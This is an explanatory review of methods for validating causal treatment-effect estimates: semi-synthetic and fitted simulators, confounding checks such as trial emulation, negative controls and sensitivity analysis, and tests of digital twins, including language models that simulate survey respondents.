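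Panagopoulos also measured agreement between metrics with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two metrics rank all the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.355 between two ranking metrics, which means they put about 68% of pairs of methods in the same order. Between a ranking metric and a counterfactual one, it averaged 0.256, or about 63% of pairs. The difference is statistically significant (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶) but small, and even the ranking metrics do not agree with each other very well.

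### From simulated to real data

The real datasets range from 1,566 people in a study of quitting smoking to almost 14 million in Criteo. The X-learner and DragonNet had the best average ranks on the semi-synthetic data, but the DR-learner and R-learner ranked best on the real data. The three best methods by counterfactual metrics on simulated data were the X-learner and T-learner with XGBoost, and DragonNet. None was among the best on real data, where the S-learner with XGBoost came first.

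Some of these changes in rank may be noise. On one of the two email-marketing datasets, the effect among the top 20% was between 0.07 and 0.10 for all 19 methods, so small differences determined their ranks.

Criteo allows a closer comparison because its real and simulated versions share the same characteristics and treatment assignments and differ only in outcomes. Panagopoulos had the resources to run only six methods on it, once each. The T-learner with XGBoost ranked first on the simulated outcomes, judged by counterfactual metrics, and the S-learner and X-learner with XGBoost tied for second. The X-learner with XGBoost ranked first on the real outcomes, judged by observable metrics, and the T-learner with XGBoost tied for second with an S-learner that used regression. Panagopoulos calls this incomplete transfer. The four best Qini scores on the real data were within about 1% of each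 other, so the ranking of those four methods is uncertain.

The regression S-learner had the worst PEHE of the six on the simulated outcomes, probably because of the type of outcome. When the outcome is a number, a linear model with treatment as one input predicts the same effect for everybody. When the outcome is yes or no, as with real purchases, logistic regression predicts larger effects for people who were already fairly likely to buy, which is often a good guess in advertising.

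Panagopoulos acknowledges that the results on real data cannot show which method is closest to the true individual effects. A method could do well on simulated data and badly on real data because the simulation was unrealistic or because the observable metrics did not reflect its advantage.

### Why researchers still need simulations

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic tests in a position paper, *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*. They argue that only a simulation provides the true effects, and that only a simulation lets researchers vary one assumption while holding the others fixed. They want researchers to state their design choices and test what happens when those choices change.

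The criticism of IHDP supports this argument. Curth and colleagues changed one equation in the simulation and ran it again to find out why TARNet beat the causal forest, which nobody can do with hospital records. They do not reject simulated data, but recommend using several kinds of benchmark, asking experts which simulations are plausible, and changing one thing at a time in comparisons, such as by comparing two recipes built on the same prediction model.

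Some designs keep more of the real data. Researchers can add a simulated effect to real untreated outcomes, though the simulated effect may still favour some methods. They can also drop participants selectively from a randomised trial so that it resembles ordinary records, then check whether a method recovers the trial's result. The second design uses only real outcomes, but it tests only average effects.

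### Simulators fitted to real data

A model can also learn the equations from data. RealCause, a 2020 method, does this for a well-known dataset on job training and later earnings. According to *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, the trainees come from a US employment programme and the comparison group from general surveys. RealCause fits a model of who gets trained and what people earn, then treats the effects in that model as the truth. This assumes that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding. If trainees differ from the survey respondents in some unrecorded way, the simulator's training effect will include the resulting difference in earnings, and a method that makes the same mistake will score well.

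*ProCause* (De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt, 2025) extends RealCause to business processes where the order of events matters, such as a bank deciding when to intervene in a loan case. It uses real cases to fit one model of which action each case receives and another of the outcome given the action, then generates outcomes for the actions not taken. RealCause always uses the TARNet design, but ProCause can use TARNet, an S-learner, a T-learner or the average of the three. In tests on a separate simulator with known outcomes, TARNet was not always the best choice, and the average was the most reliable.

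De Moor and colleagues also check whether the generated outcomes resemble the recorded ones in two real datasets, but only for the actions that cases received. Curth and colleagues expect fitted simulators to favour methods similar to the model that generated the data. Averaging three models probably reduces this bias without removing it. A simulator that draws a case's two outcomes separately also makes the cross-world assumption that they are independent among similar cases.

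### Models trained on simulated worlds

Some recent models learn to predict counterfactuals from simulations alone. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses many artificial worlds, each with 3 to 64 variables, a random causal graph, random equations and random noise. In every world, the model receives the records of about half the people. It then receives another person's full record, including the outcome, and predicts what that outcome would have been under a different treatment. The simulator computes the correct answer by rerunning the same person with the new treatment and the same noise.

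CAFE had lower error than seven other methods on six of the seven datasets in a standard synthetic benchmark. But its training worlds and these datasets all have additive noise, the assumption behind shifting a person's outcome by the CATE. On one of the datasets, a model that predicts only averages had an error of 0.58. Shifting each person's recorded outcome by that model's estimated effect reduced the error to 0.04, close to CAFE's 0.03. In the earlier example with U, the no-effect model has additive noise and the reversal model does not, so a model trained on worlds with additive noise would learn to predict no effect.

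Han and colleagues show how much the choice of training worlds matters, using errors that could not be calculated with real data. They retrained CAFE only on worlds in which the treatment affects nothing but the outcome. Retraining hardly changed the errors in test worlds of that kind, but it raised the error from 0.00 to 1.20 in a world where the outcome influences the treatment.

Another test used six causal models of three variables that all produce the same data. If a person's treatment had been higher by d, the outcome would be unchanged in three of the models, higher by d/2 in two, and higher by d/3 in one. With 1,000 records, CAFE came close to the correct distribution, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Those probabilities come from assuming the six models are equally likely, and more records would not change them.

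CAFE also did well on a physics-based simulator of a factory line that fell outside its assumptions. It predicted whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. At one force, CAFE was right for 98% of parts, but simply predicting that every part would keep its actual result was right for 93%. At a higher force, CAFE was right for 100% and the simple rule for only 12%. Another method also scored exactly 100% there, so perhaps every part has the same result at that force and a single prediction for all parts would do as well.

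*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Stumpf and Quinzan, 2026) tests whether its model uses information about the individual or only predicts the population average. The model is a graph neural process, a network that takes a set of records as context and passes information between variables. It is compared with a control that uses the true equations to predict the population's average outcome under the new action and ignores the person's own record. In a simulated world of loan applicants with seven variables, the model's squared error was 0.00007, compared with 0.13 for the control and 0.014 for copying the person's actual record. In a harder world, where noise multiplies other variables, the errors were 0.0002 for the model and 0.0038 for the control. The model's much lower error in both worlds shows that it was using information about the individual.

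The model learned to predict counterfactuals from pairs of actual and counterfactual records drawn from the same simulated world as the test, which no hospital could supply. A version trained only on random simulated worlds still beat methods trained without counterfactuals. In both cases, the model learned from the training pairs how a person's two outcomes are related. In one two-variable test, Stumpf and Quinzan set the correlation between a person's background noise in the actual and alternative worlds at 0.625. The standard deviation of the model's predictions fell from 0.59 with 5 context records to 0.44 with 250, the spread that remains even when the equations are known.

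The researchers' one test on real data used chest X-rays, for which they had no true counterfactuals. The model generated each patient's X-ray at a different age, and a separate classifier estimated the age shown in the new image. The estimates differed from the requested age by 2.7 years on average. This shows that the images look like X-rays of people about that age, but not that these patients' chests would have looked like that.

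## What if the records leave out why people were treated?

Outside randomised trials, checks on predicted effects assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) point out in *Precision psychiatry* that expert knowledge can make this assumption more plausible but cannot guarantee it, because some of these factors are unknown and others are missing from the data. Hidden confounding leaves no visible gap in the records, unlike a decision that prevents anyone from observing an outcome, such as whether a rejected borrower would have repaid.

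Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. With or without it, 40% of frail patients and 10% of robust patients die. Doctors treat half of all patients, mostly robust ones, and the records don't show who is frail.

| | Frail | Robust | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Untreated | 80% | 20% | 34% |

The drug seems to prevent 18 deaths per 100 patients, but 25% would die whether everyone took it or nobody did. More records shrink the margin of error around the apparent benefit, from 3.7 points with 2,000 records to 0.4 with 200,000, but they don't correct the estimate.

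A model that predicts a 16% risk with the drug and a 34% risk without it matches held-out records perfectly, even though the drug has no benefit. Weighting by the chance of treatment doesn't reveal the error, because everyone in the records seems to have the same 50% chance. The doubly robust pseudo-outcomes average 18 points, so a model that predicts an 18-point benefit looks perfectly calibrated and scores better than one that correctly predicts no benefit. To find the error, an analyst needs information from outside these records.

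### Repeating a known trial in the records

A randomised trial in the same population would expose the error. With 1,000 people in each arm, about 25% of each arm would die, and the difference in death rates would have a margin of error of 3.8 points, small enough to rule out an 18-point benefit. But by Kallus's bounds, even after a perfect trial, the share of patients the drug kills could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

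Researchers often use records because no trial covers the patients they care about, but they can still test their methods on a question that a trial has answered. In target trial emulation, they write down the trial's protocol, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts, and apply it to the records. This prevents design errors such as immortal time bias, but it cannot supply missing reasons for treatment. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* gives the example of statins for older adults. Besides cholesterol, doctors consider frailty and life expectancy, and administrative databases rarely contain those judgements.

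*Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (Krüger, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2025) used US insurance claims to emulate SUSTAIN-6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide against placebo. It compared people starting semaglutide with similar people starting sitagliptin, the stand-in for placebo. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare event rates in the two groups. A ratio below 1 favours semaglutide.

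| Outcome | Emulation (95% interval) | Trial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or death | 0.68 (0.60–0.77) | 0.74 (0.58–0.95) |
| Heart attack | 0.70 (0.57–0.86) | 0.74 (0.51–1.08) |
| Stroke | 0.82 (0.65–1.03) | 0.61 (0.38–0.99) |
| Death from any cause | 0.58 (0.48–0.71) | 1.05 (0.74–1.50) |

The emulation and the trial agreed well on the combined outcome, but the emulation found a 42% lower death rate with semaglutide, while the trial found no reduction. Krüger and colleagues consider this a sign of residual confounding. Matching had balanced the recorded characteristics, and in the broader group of patients they studied next, both treatment groups had the same average score on a frailty index computed from claims. Such an index may miss what a doctor notices in person. They left death out of the semaglutide comparison for that broader group and reported only heart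 attack and stroke.

They also emulated SURPASS-CVOT, a trial of tirzepatide against dulaglutide, and fixed their protocol before the trial's results came out. Their hazard ratio for the combined outcome was 0.83, compared with 0.92 in the trial, and the results for death also agreed.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 such pairs. The correlation between the emulated and trial effects was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation followed the trial's design closely. On average, the emulations did not overestimate or underestimate the benefit of treatment. In 79% of pairs, the two estimates differed by no more than chance could explain, though imprecise estimates can meet that standard even when they are far apart. Only half of the pairs agreed on both the direction of the effect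 and its statistical significance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancies mainly to differences in design rather than to an inherent failing of observational data, and the better agreement among close emulations supports this explanation. But all the emulations came after the trials, so the researchers could have known the trial results, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful emulations may have gone unpublished. They also cite a review by Hemkens and colleagues of studies of routine health records published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies tended to overestimate treatment effects markedly.

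Observational methods that work in medicine may not work in other fields. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) cites an older review that found little systematic difference between the results of observational medical studies and those of trials. It contrasts this with research on advertising, where common observational methods often failed to measure an advert's true effect.

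### Errors that cancel on average

Agreement on the average effect can hide large errors in subgroups. Suppose doctors give the useless drug mostly to robust patients among the under-60s, as before, but mostly to frail patients among older people, who have fewer alternatives. If the two age groups are the same size, the records show these death rates.

| | Deaths, treated | Deaths, untreated | Apparent benefit | True benefit |
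|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 16% | 34% | 18 points | 0 |
| 60 or over | 34% | 16% | −18 points | 0 |
| Everyone | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

A trial would confirm the average exactly, but a model trained on these records would recommend the drug to everyone under 60 and warn everyone else against it. A trial of 2,000 people could expose the problem if someone compared the results by age, since the margin of error in each half would be about 5 points. It would be far too small to reveal the same error if it affected only 1% of patients.

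De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups*, developed a test for whether the trial and the records differ by more than a chosen tolerance for any kind of person. They tried it on marketing data from 64,000 customers after adding different biases to 12 subgroups. The biases cancelled almost exactly on average, and the largest affected only 12% of the records. The test detected bias close to the true maximum when a neural network modelled how the bias varied between customers. With a linear model, which was too simple, it overestimated the bias.

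They also applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, whose trial and observational study of hormone therapy seemed to conflict. The observational data suggested that the therapy protects the hearts of women aged 60 or under who are within ten years of menopause, but the trial had too few cardiac events among these women to settle the question. De Bartolomeis and colleagues calculated that a bias of 0.32 would explain away the apparent benefit. Their test gave a lower limit of 0.25 for the largest bias in any subgroup, compared with 0.11 from a test of the average alone. Because 0.25 is below 0.32, they did not reject the observational result, which agrees with current medical opinion. However, the actual bias could still be above 0.32.

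Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that this weakness is general. Trial data can show that CATEs estimated from records are wrong, but without further assumptions the data cannot show that they are even approximately right.

To see why, suppose a test is meant to approve estimates only if their bias stays within certain limits for every kind of patient. For any population that meets this condition, there is a nearly identical one that also contains a tiny group with an enormous bias. The group can be so small that the trial probably includes nobody from it, so the test cannot distinguish the two populations. If the test wrongly approves bad estimates at most 5% of the time, it therefore approves good ones at most 5% of the time too.

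The proof depends on bias that can jump abruptly between similar patients. Fawkes and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the bias changes smoothly, which lets them compute intervals for the CATE even for kinds of patients the trial left out. This assumption may fail if doctors follow a sharp rule, such as never prescribing a drug to people over 80.

### Scoring a model with a trial and a database

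A hospital may want to know how well a model predicts its own patients' risk under one treatment when the only relevant trial recruited a different mix of people. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to estimate the model's average error under that treatment by combining the trial with an observational database that represents the hospital's patients.

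- The observational analysis applies the outcome-modelling method that Boyer and colleagues describe to people in the database who received the treatment. It assumes no hidden confounding.
- The transportability analysis does the same with the errors of people whom the trial assigned to the treatment, but still averages over everyone in the database. It needs no treatment or outcome data from the database. It assumes that the recorded characteristics account for every relevant difference between trial participants and the hospital's patients, and that the trial included every kind of patient in the database.

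If the two results agree, Voter and colleagues suggest pooling the data for a more precise estimate. If the results disagree, at least one assumption is wrong, but the data cannot show which.

Agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. Suppose only 20% of the volunteers in the trial of the useless drug were frail, and the trial did not record frailty either.

| | Truth for the hospital's patients | Estimate from the database | Estimate from the trial |
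|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if everyone takes the drug | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Deaths if nobody takes it | 25% | 34% | 16% |

A model that predicts a 16% risk with the drug would look accurate in both analyses, although the true risk is 25%. Frailty, the hidden factor, makes people less likely to receive the drug and less likely to join the trial, so both analyses underestimate this risk by the same amount. The problem shows up only in the estimates of risk without the drug.

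Voter and colleagues applied the method to 1,686 people in the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which let patients who refused randomisation join an observational study instead. They scored a model that predicted death within ten years. The two analyses gave similar scores for surgery but slightly different scores for medicine alone. The difference may point to a mild violation of one of the assumptions. The study did not record earlier operations on the aorta or other arteries outside the heart, which help predict long-term survival.

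### Outcomes that the drug cannot affect

Without a trial, an analyst can check for hidden differences between treated and untreated patients with a negative control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect but which depends on the same hidden factors as the outcome of interest. Suppose the drug has no effect on bones, and 10% of frail patients and 1% of robust patients break a hip. In the records, 2.8% of treated patients and 8.2% of untreated patients would then break a hip. Since the drug cannot have caused this difference, the two groups must differ in some unrecorded way.

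Researchers think that a Covid vaccine cannot prevent infection in the first ten days, so *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes using infections in that period as a negative control. A method that finds protection against infection during those days is biased. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of flu vaccination in elderly people, used hospitalisation for respiratory infection outside the flu season as its control. The researchers considered residual confounding unlikely if the 95% interval for the vaccine's effect on this outcome included the value for no effect. But in a small study, a wide interval could include that value despite serious confounding.

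A treatment can also serve as the control. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* describes a study of whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause seizures. The control is macrolides, which treat similar infections but don't increase the risk of seizures. If people taking macrolides also seem to have more seizures, the infection is probably responsible.

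A negative control detects only the hidden factors that affect it. If doctors withheld the drug from patients with early signs of cancer, cancer deaths could distort the comparison without changing the number of broken hips.

The recorded data sometimes contain signs that unrecorded factors affected who was treated. *Bringing credibility to observational research in critical care* discusses intensive-care patients who received the sedative dexmedetomidine. According to the records, they were sicker than other patients, but they died less often. This pattern is not conclusive, because a real benefit from the drug could also produce it.

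The people who made the decisions may know what is missing. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko and Okanović (2026) use a matching method to select pairs of patients and ask clinicians why only one patient in each pair was treated. For example, a doctor might answer that the untreated patient was frail, and the hospital could then start recording frailty. The method can find only reasons that doctors are aware of and willing to give. Plečko and Okanović also report strong evidence of hidden confounding in intensive-care records.

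### Natural experiments

Some study designs do not rely on a record of every confounder. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions* mentions instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and difference-in-differences, each with its own assumptions.

An instrumental variable is something that changes who gets treated but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty, and one prescribes the drug to 70% of patients and the other to 30%. If the drug really prevented 18 deaths per 100 patients, the first doctor's patients would die 7.2 percentage points less often (18 × 0.4). But 25% of each doctor's patients die, so the apparent benefit must come from confounding. This reasoning fails if the doctors differ in another way that affects survival. Even when it works, it gives only the average effect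 on patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see.

A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cut-off for treatment, so it reveals little about people far from the cut-off. A difference-in-differences design compares the change in outcomes at a hospital that adopts a drug with the change at one that does not. It assumes that outcomes at both hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way.

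### How strong would the hidden factor have to be?

When no outside check is available, an analyst can calculate how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) gives formulas for a common version of this calculation, called the marginal sensitivity model.

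1. Choose a number Λ, the largest factor by which unrecorded information could change anyone's odds of treatment. In the example, everyone seems to have a 50% chance of treatment, which is odds of 1. With Λ = 2, a patient's real odds could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2, which is a chance of 33% to 67%.
2. Find the range of outcomes that each group could have had under the other action. By Bayes' theorem, the untreated patients' death rate with the drug would be between half and twice the treated patients' 16%, or 8% to 32%. The treated patients' death rate without the drug would be between 17% and 67%. The upper limit is 67% rather than twice 34%, because the survival rate of 66% can at most halve.
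3. Combine the observed and unobserved halves. If everyone took the drug, between 12% and 24% would die. If nobody did, between 25.5% and 50.5% would die. The benefit is therefore between 1.5 and 38.5 points.
4. Raise Λ until the range includes no benefit.

| Λ | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if nobody is treated | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 16% | 34% | 18 |
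| 1.5 | 13.3–20% | 28.3–42.5% | 8.3 to 29.2 |
| 2 | 12–24% | 25.5–50.5% | 1.5 to 38.5 |
| 2.125 | 11.8–25% | 25–51.5% | 0 to 39.7 |
| 4 | 10–40% | 21.3–58.8% | −18.8 to 48.8 |

The conclusion can reverse once Λ exceeds 2.125, so the analyst must judge whether an unrecorded factor that strong is plausible. Robust patients actually have an 80% chance of treatment (odds of 4) and frail patients have a 20% chance (odds of 1/4), so the true Λ is 4. An analyst who thought that no hidden factor could more than double the odds would wrongly conclude that the drug works.

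The reversal point is lower than 4 because the calculation assumes the worst case, a hidden factor as closely related to death as Λ allows. Frailty predicts death less well, so it has to shift the odds further to produce the same false benefit. A Λ above 2.125 therefore means only that the drug may be useless.

The E-value, a simpler measure, is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole effect. *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* reports an E-value of 1.98 for the diabetes drug empagliflozin and describes a hidden factor that strong as unlikely. The E-value in the example is higher, about 3.7, but frailty is still strong enough to explain the whole effect, because frail patients are four times as likely to die as robust ones and four times as common among the untreated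 as among the treated.

A trial can reduce the guesswork about Λ. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses a trial's result to calculate the minimum amount of confounding in the records. If a trial found that 25% of patients died in each arm, Λ would have to be at least 2.125, because the records and that result would be inconsistent with any smaller value. Fawkes and colleagues' theorem implies that, without further assumptions, no trial can give a useful upper limit. To use the records for patients outside the trial, an analyst must therefore still argue, from knowledge of how doctors choose treatments, that the confounding is not much stronger than the minimum.

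## How are digital twins and language models that simulate a person tested?

A digital twin is a computer model meant to simulate how one particular person would respond to different actions. In medicine, it may simulate a patient's tumour using genetic data. In social science, it is usually a large language model that is given a description of a real person and answers questions as that person would. ecancer's *Scientists create cancer patients digital twins to predict how well treatments may* describes two hoped-for uses of twins made by Concr, a British company. Doctors might try several treatments on a patient's twin before choosing one, and the twins of patients in a trial might together replace its control group.

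Digital twins that replace a control group only have to predict the average outcome without the drug accurately. Helping to choose a treatment is more demanding because the twin has to accurately predict the difference between one patient's two potential outcomes.

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* defines a twin as a function of the person's characteristics, the action, and a random number that stands for everything else about the person. To simulate an individual effect, the analyst runs the function twice, changing only the action. Reusing the random number builds in a cross-world assumption about how the person's outcomes under the two actions are related. This assumption is easy to overlook with language models. If the analyst asks for the two outcomes in separate requests, the model draws fresh randomness each time, so the outcomes are independent among similar people. Asking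 for both in one request creates some other relation, but gives no evidence that the relation is correct.

### Five levels of validation

The framework sorts checks into levels, and the last column lists the ways a twin can pass each level and still be wrong.

| Level | What the analyst compares | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulated and recorded outcomes as a whole, separately for treated and untreated people | Errors that cancel out across subgroups |
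| 1 | The same, among people with similar characteristics | Which person in a subgroup gets which outcome |
| 2 | Each person's simulated and recorded outcome under the action they received | The outcome under the other action |
| 3 | The simulated average effect and the effect in a randomised trial | How each person's two outcomes are related |
| 4 | Results under different assumptions about that relation, and in cases where the true effect is known to be zero | The relation itself, since these tests show only how much it matters |

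Levels 0 to 2 test a twin only on actions that people received. Extending the result to actions they did not receive requires assuming that the twin is about as accurate for those actions, an assumption known in the framework as transportability across arms. This is more plausible for two doses of one drug than for a drug and an operation. One way to look for violations is to run the twin under two conditions that should give identical results, such as two identical placebos, and see whether its accuracy differs.

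Even passing level 3 does not establish the effect on each person. In the framework's example, two digital twins predict the same average effect and pass levels 0 to 3 equally well. But one predicts that 87% of people benefit and the other predicts 61%, because they use different correlations between a person's two outcomes.

### Accuracy on outcomes that happened

A digital twin can predict recorded outcomes well even if the part that simulates alternatives is useless. In *Beyond static risk scores*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a model that simulates how a patient's condition would change before surgery under different preparations, such as a change of medication. On 6,000 test patients, it predicted complications with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.861 for the best of 14 other methods. Removing the module that compares alternative preparations lowered the AUC only to 0.876 and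 slightly improved calibration, so the AUC barely tests that module.

*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, to predict what return an online loan would have earned at a different interest rate. Yang first tested the model on 10,000 loans at their actual rates, and called accuracy there necessary but not sufficient for good counterfactuals.

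GPT-3.5's predictions explained 2.84% of the variation in loan returns when the prompt included machine-learning predictions for the same loan, and at most 1.97% without them. A standard machine-learning method explained 3.48%. Yang had to rescale GPT-3.5's predictions because the raw ones were worse than predicting the average return for every loan.

Higher accuracy would not have shown that the model could predict the effect of a different interest rate. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more, so a model can predict returns well by learning that high rates go with default. It may then overstate how many defaults a lower rate would prevent.

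### A blind test on a randomised trial

Concr's software, FarrSight, uses data from more than 190,000 patients to simulate each patient's tumour and its response to each treatment. An early test used COMPASS, a non-randomised study of chemotherapy for advanced pancreatic cancer. In *Multi-modal digital twin model outperforms conventional biomarker stratification in pancreatic cancer*, Griffiths, Knox and colleagues (2026) compared a marker derived from FarrSight with a conventional genetic one.

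FarrSight and the conventional marker were about equally good at predicting whether chemotherapy would control the disease among 168 patients with the more common tumour type (AUC 0.59–0.60). Among 38 patients with an aggressive type, the AUC was 0.72 for FarrSight and 0.45 for the conventional marker. FarrSight classified 25 of the 38 correctly and the conventional marker 18. Predicting that every patient's cancer would progress would have been right for 21. Griffiths and colleagues describe the findings as proof of concept.

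A stronger test followed in October 2026, using the *PASS-01* (2025) trial, which randomly assigned patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer to one of two standard treatments, modified FOLFIRINOX (a combination of several drugs) or gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel. Concr made its predictions without seeing any outcomes, and researchers at University Health Network in Toronto scored them. Cambridge Enterprise, whose venture arm invests in Concr, announced the results in *Independent test shows Concr's 'digital twins' predict...* (2026).

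The researchers could assess 115 of the 160 patients. The AUC for disease control was 0.74. Chemotherapy controlled the cancer in 76% of the patients for whom FarrSight had predicted control and in 48% of the others.

These are good results for predicting how patients will do on the treatment they received, and because of the blinding, Concr could not have tuned its predictions to the trial. But they do not test whether the model can help choose between treatments. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours that either treatment controls 76% of the time, and the rest have fast-growing tumours that either treatment controls 48% of the time. A model that could only tell the two kinds of tumour apart would produce the same figures, but it would not help in choosing a treatment.

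Only one published figure concerns FarrSight's choice of treatment. The trial assigned treatments at random, and patients who happened to get the one FarrSight favoured had a 26% lower risk of death than those who got the other. The comparison is fair, but there are two reasons to give it little weight.

One problem is that the treatments were not equally good on average. The review *Pancreatic Cancer* gives a hazard ratio for death in PASS-01 of 1.57 for FOLFIRINOX compared with gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel. This means the risk of death was 36% lower on gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel, so a rule that recommended it to everyone would have scored better than FarrSight's 26%, although the two figures may cover slightly different patients. We would expect even a program that recommended gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel to five in six patients, chosen at random, to score about 26%. Comparing FarrSight's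 choices with random ones that give each treatment to the same number of patients, as Imai and Li do for treatment policies, would show whether it had matched patients to drugs.

The other reason is the size of the trial. The announcement gives no confidence interval, but the number of deaths limits how narrow it can be. Even if all 115 patients had died, the 95% interval would run from a risk about 49% lower to one about 7% higher.

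Yesil Science's *AI fails to predict pancreatic cancer drug choice* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Quan and colleagues tested other models on the same trial. The main model, MULTIPL, combines clinical data, tissue images and genetic sequences. The researchers trained it on 268 COMPASS patients. Patients it rated high-risk died at 1.62 times the rate of those it rated low-risk.

Among patients for whom MULTIPL recommended gemcitabine and nab-paclitaxel, the hazard ratio for death was 0.47 in favour of that treatment, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.82. This doesn't show that MULTIPL matched patients to the better treatment, because the ratio for the whole trial was 0.64, well within that interval. Among patients for whom it recommended FOLFIRINOX, survival was the same on both treatments. The preprint's main question was whether any model or biomarker could predict which treatment would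 delay the cancer's progression for longer, and none did so significantly.

This failure is also weak evidence. Even if the cancer had progressed in all 160 patients, the hazard ratios in two groups of equal size would have had to differ by a factor of about 1.9 for the difference to be statistically significant. PASS-01 was large enough to test predictions of how patients would do, but not to detect a moderate ability to choose between the drugs.

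Twins can also predict the result of a whole trial. The ASCO Post's *Scientists develop a digital twin model to predict cancer treatment responses* describes an earlier study in which Concr simulated eight past randomised trials of cancer drugs. The team knew the results of the first four but not the last four. This is a level 3 test, since it concerns the difference between treatments, but only on average. There were also only four blind trials, so someone who picked the better arm by tossing a coin would be right about all of them one time in sixteen.

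### Language models that answer as a particular person

Language models are particularly hard to test on past results because they may have read about them during training. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, therefore included new and unpublished experiments in their 19 studies at Columbia University. To create each participant's digital twin, they gave GPT-4.1 that person's answers to 500 earlier questions about demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The participants and their twins then answered the same new questions, which produced 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

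Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that is off by 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7 has an accuracy of 75%. The twins averaged 74.8%, while random answers scored 62.9%. People from the same panel had earlier answered a set of questions twice, and their two sets of answers agreed at 81.7%.

The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was only 0.20. If answers follow bell curves, this means that the twins' answers rank two people in the correct order about 56% of the time.

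Peng and colleagues also built twins from demographic facts alone. The accuracy of these twins was not significantly different from that of the full twins (p = 0.37), although the full twins had higher correlations. On one question about lack of control, the extra information raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89% to 91%. A study that reports accuracy alone could therefore miss most of what the personal information adds and make a twin with no personal information look impressive.

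The twins did have some practical value, since a conventional machine-learning model would have needed the real answers of about 180 participants in each new study to match their correlation. But the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from averaging the answers of eight to ten real people. They did worse on political questions, and better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views.

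Newer models have not closed the gap. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several on data from the same panel. Accuracy across 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

They also checked 16 experimental effects that the human participants showed, such as choosing differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. This is closer to a counterfactual test because the effects concern how answers change when the question changes. The weakest model reproduced 5 of the 16. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models.

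Many of the failures occurred because the models answered more rationally than people do. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries some risk, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of only 0.2% to 9.4% among the simulated people. When people estimate how many African countries there are, an arbitrary number shown beforehand influences their answers, but several models gave the correct number, 54. A developer who tested only whether twins answer correctly would count this as success, but it makes them poor stand-ins for people.

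A prompt can also change more than the researcher intends. Zhang and Ma give the example of telling a model that a person is 65, which may lead it to simulate someone who is retired, less healthy or on a different income. If a researcher changes only the age in the prompt, the simulated difference then includes the effects of those other changes. Similarly, a model told that a patient received a stronger drug may simulate a sicker patient, and so repeat the confounding in hospital records.

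### Agreement with clinicians

Some developers compare a twin's suggestions with what doctors did. Li and colleagues did this for 2,400 surgical patients. Among those with good outcomes, the model's suggestion matched the clinicians' decision in 76.2% of cases. The figure was 71.8% in a separate database from other hospitals. Agreement ranged from 64.8% for the timing of the operation to 81.3% for medication. Li and colleagues state that agreement does not estimate clinical benefit.

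A harmful suggestion can reach the same score. Suppose doctors choose at random which patients get physiotherapy before an operation.

| | Patients | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy | 800 | 560 | 240 |
| No physiotherapy | 200 | 180 | 20 |

Physiotherapy lowers the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 70%. A model that always suggests it still matches the doctors' choice in 560 of the 740 cases with good outcomes (76%), but only because physiotherapy is common. Among patients with bad outcomes, the match is even higher, at 92%.

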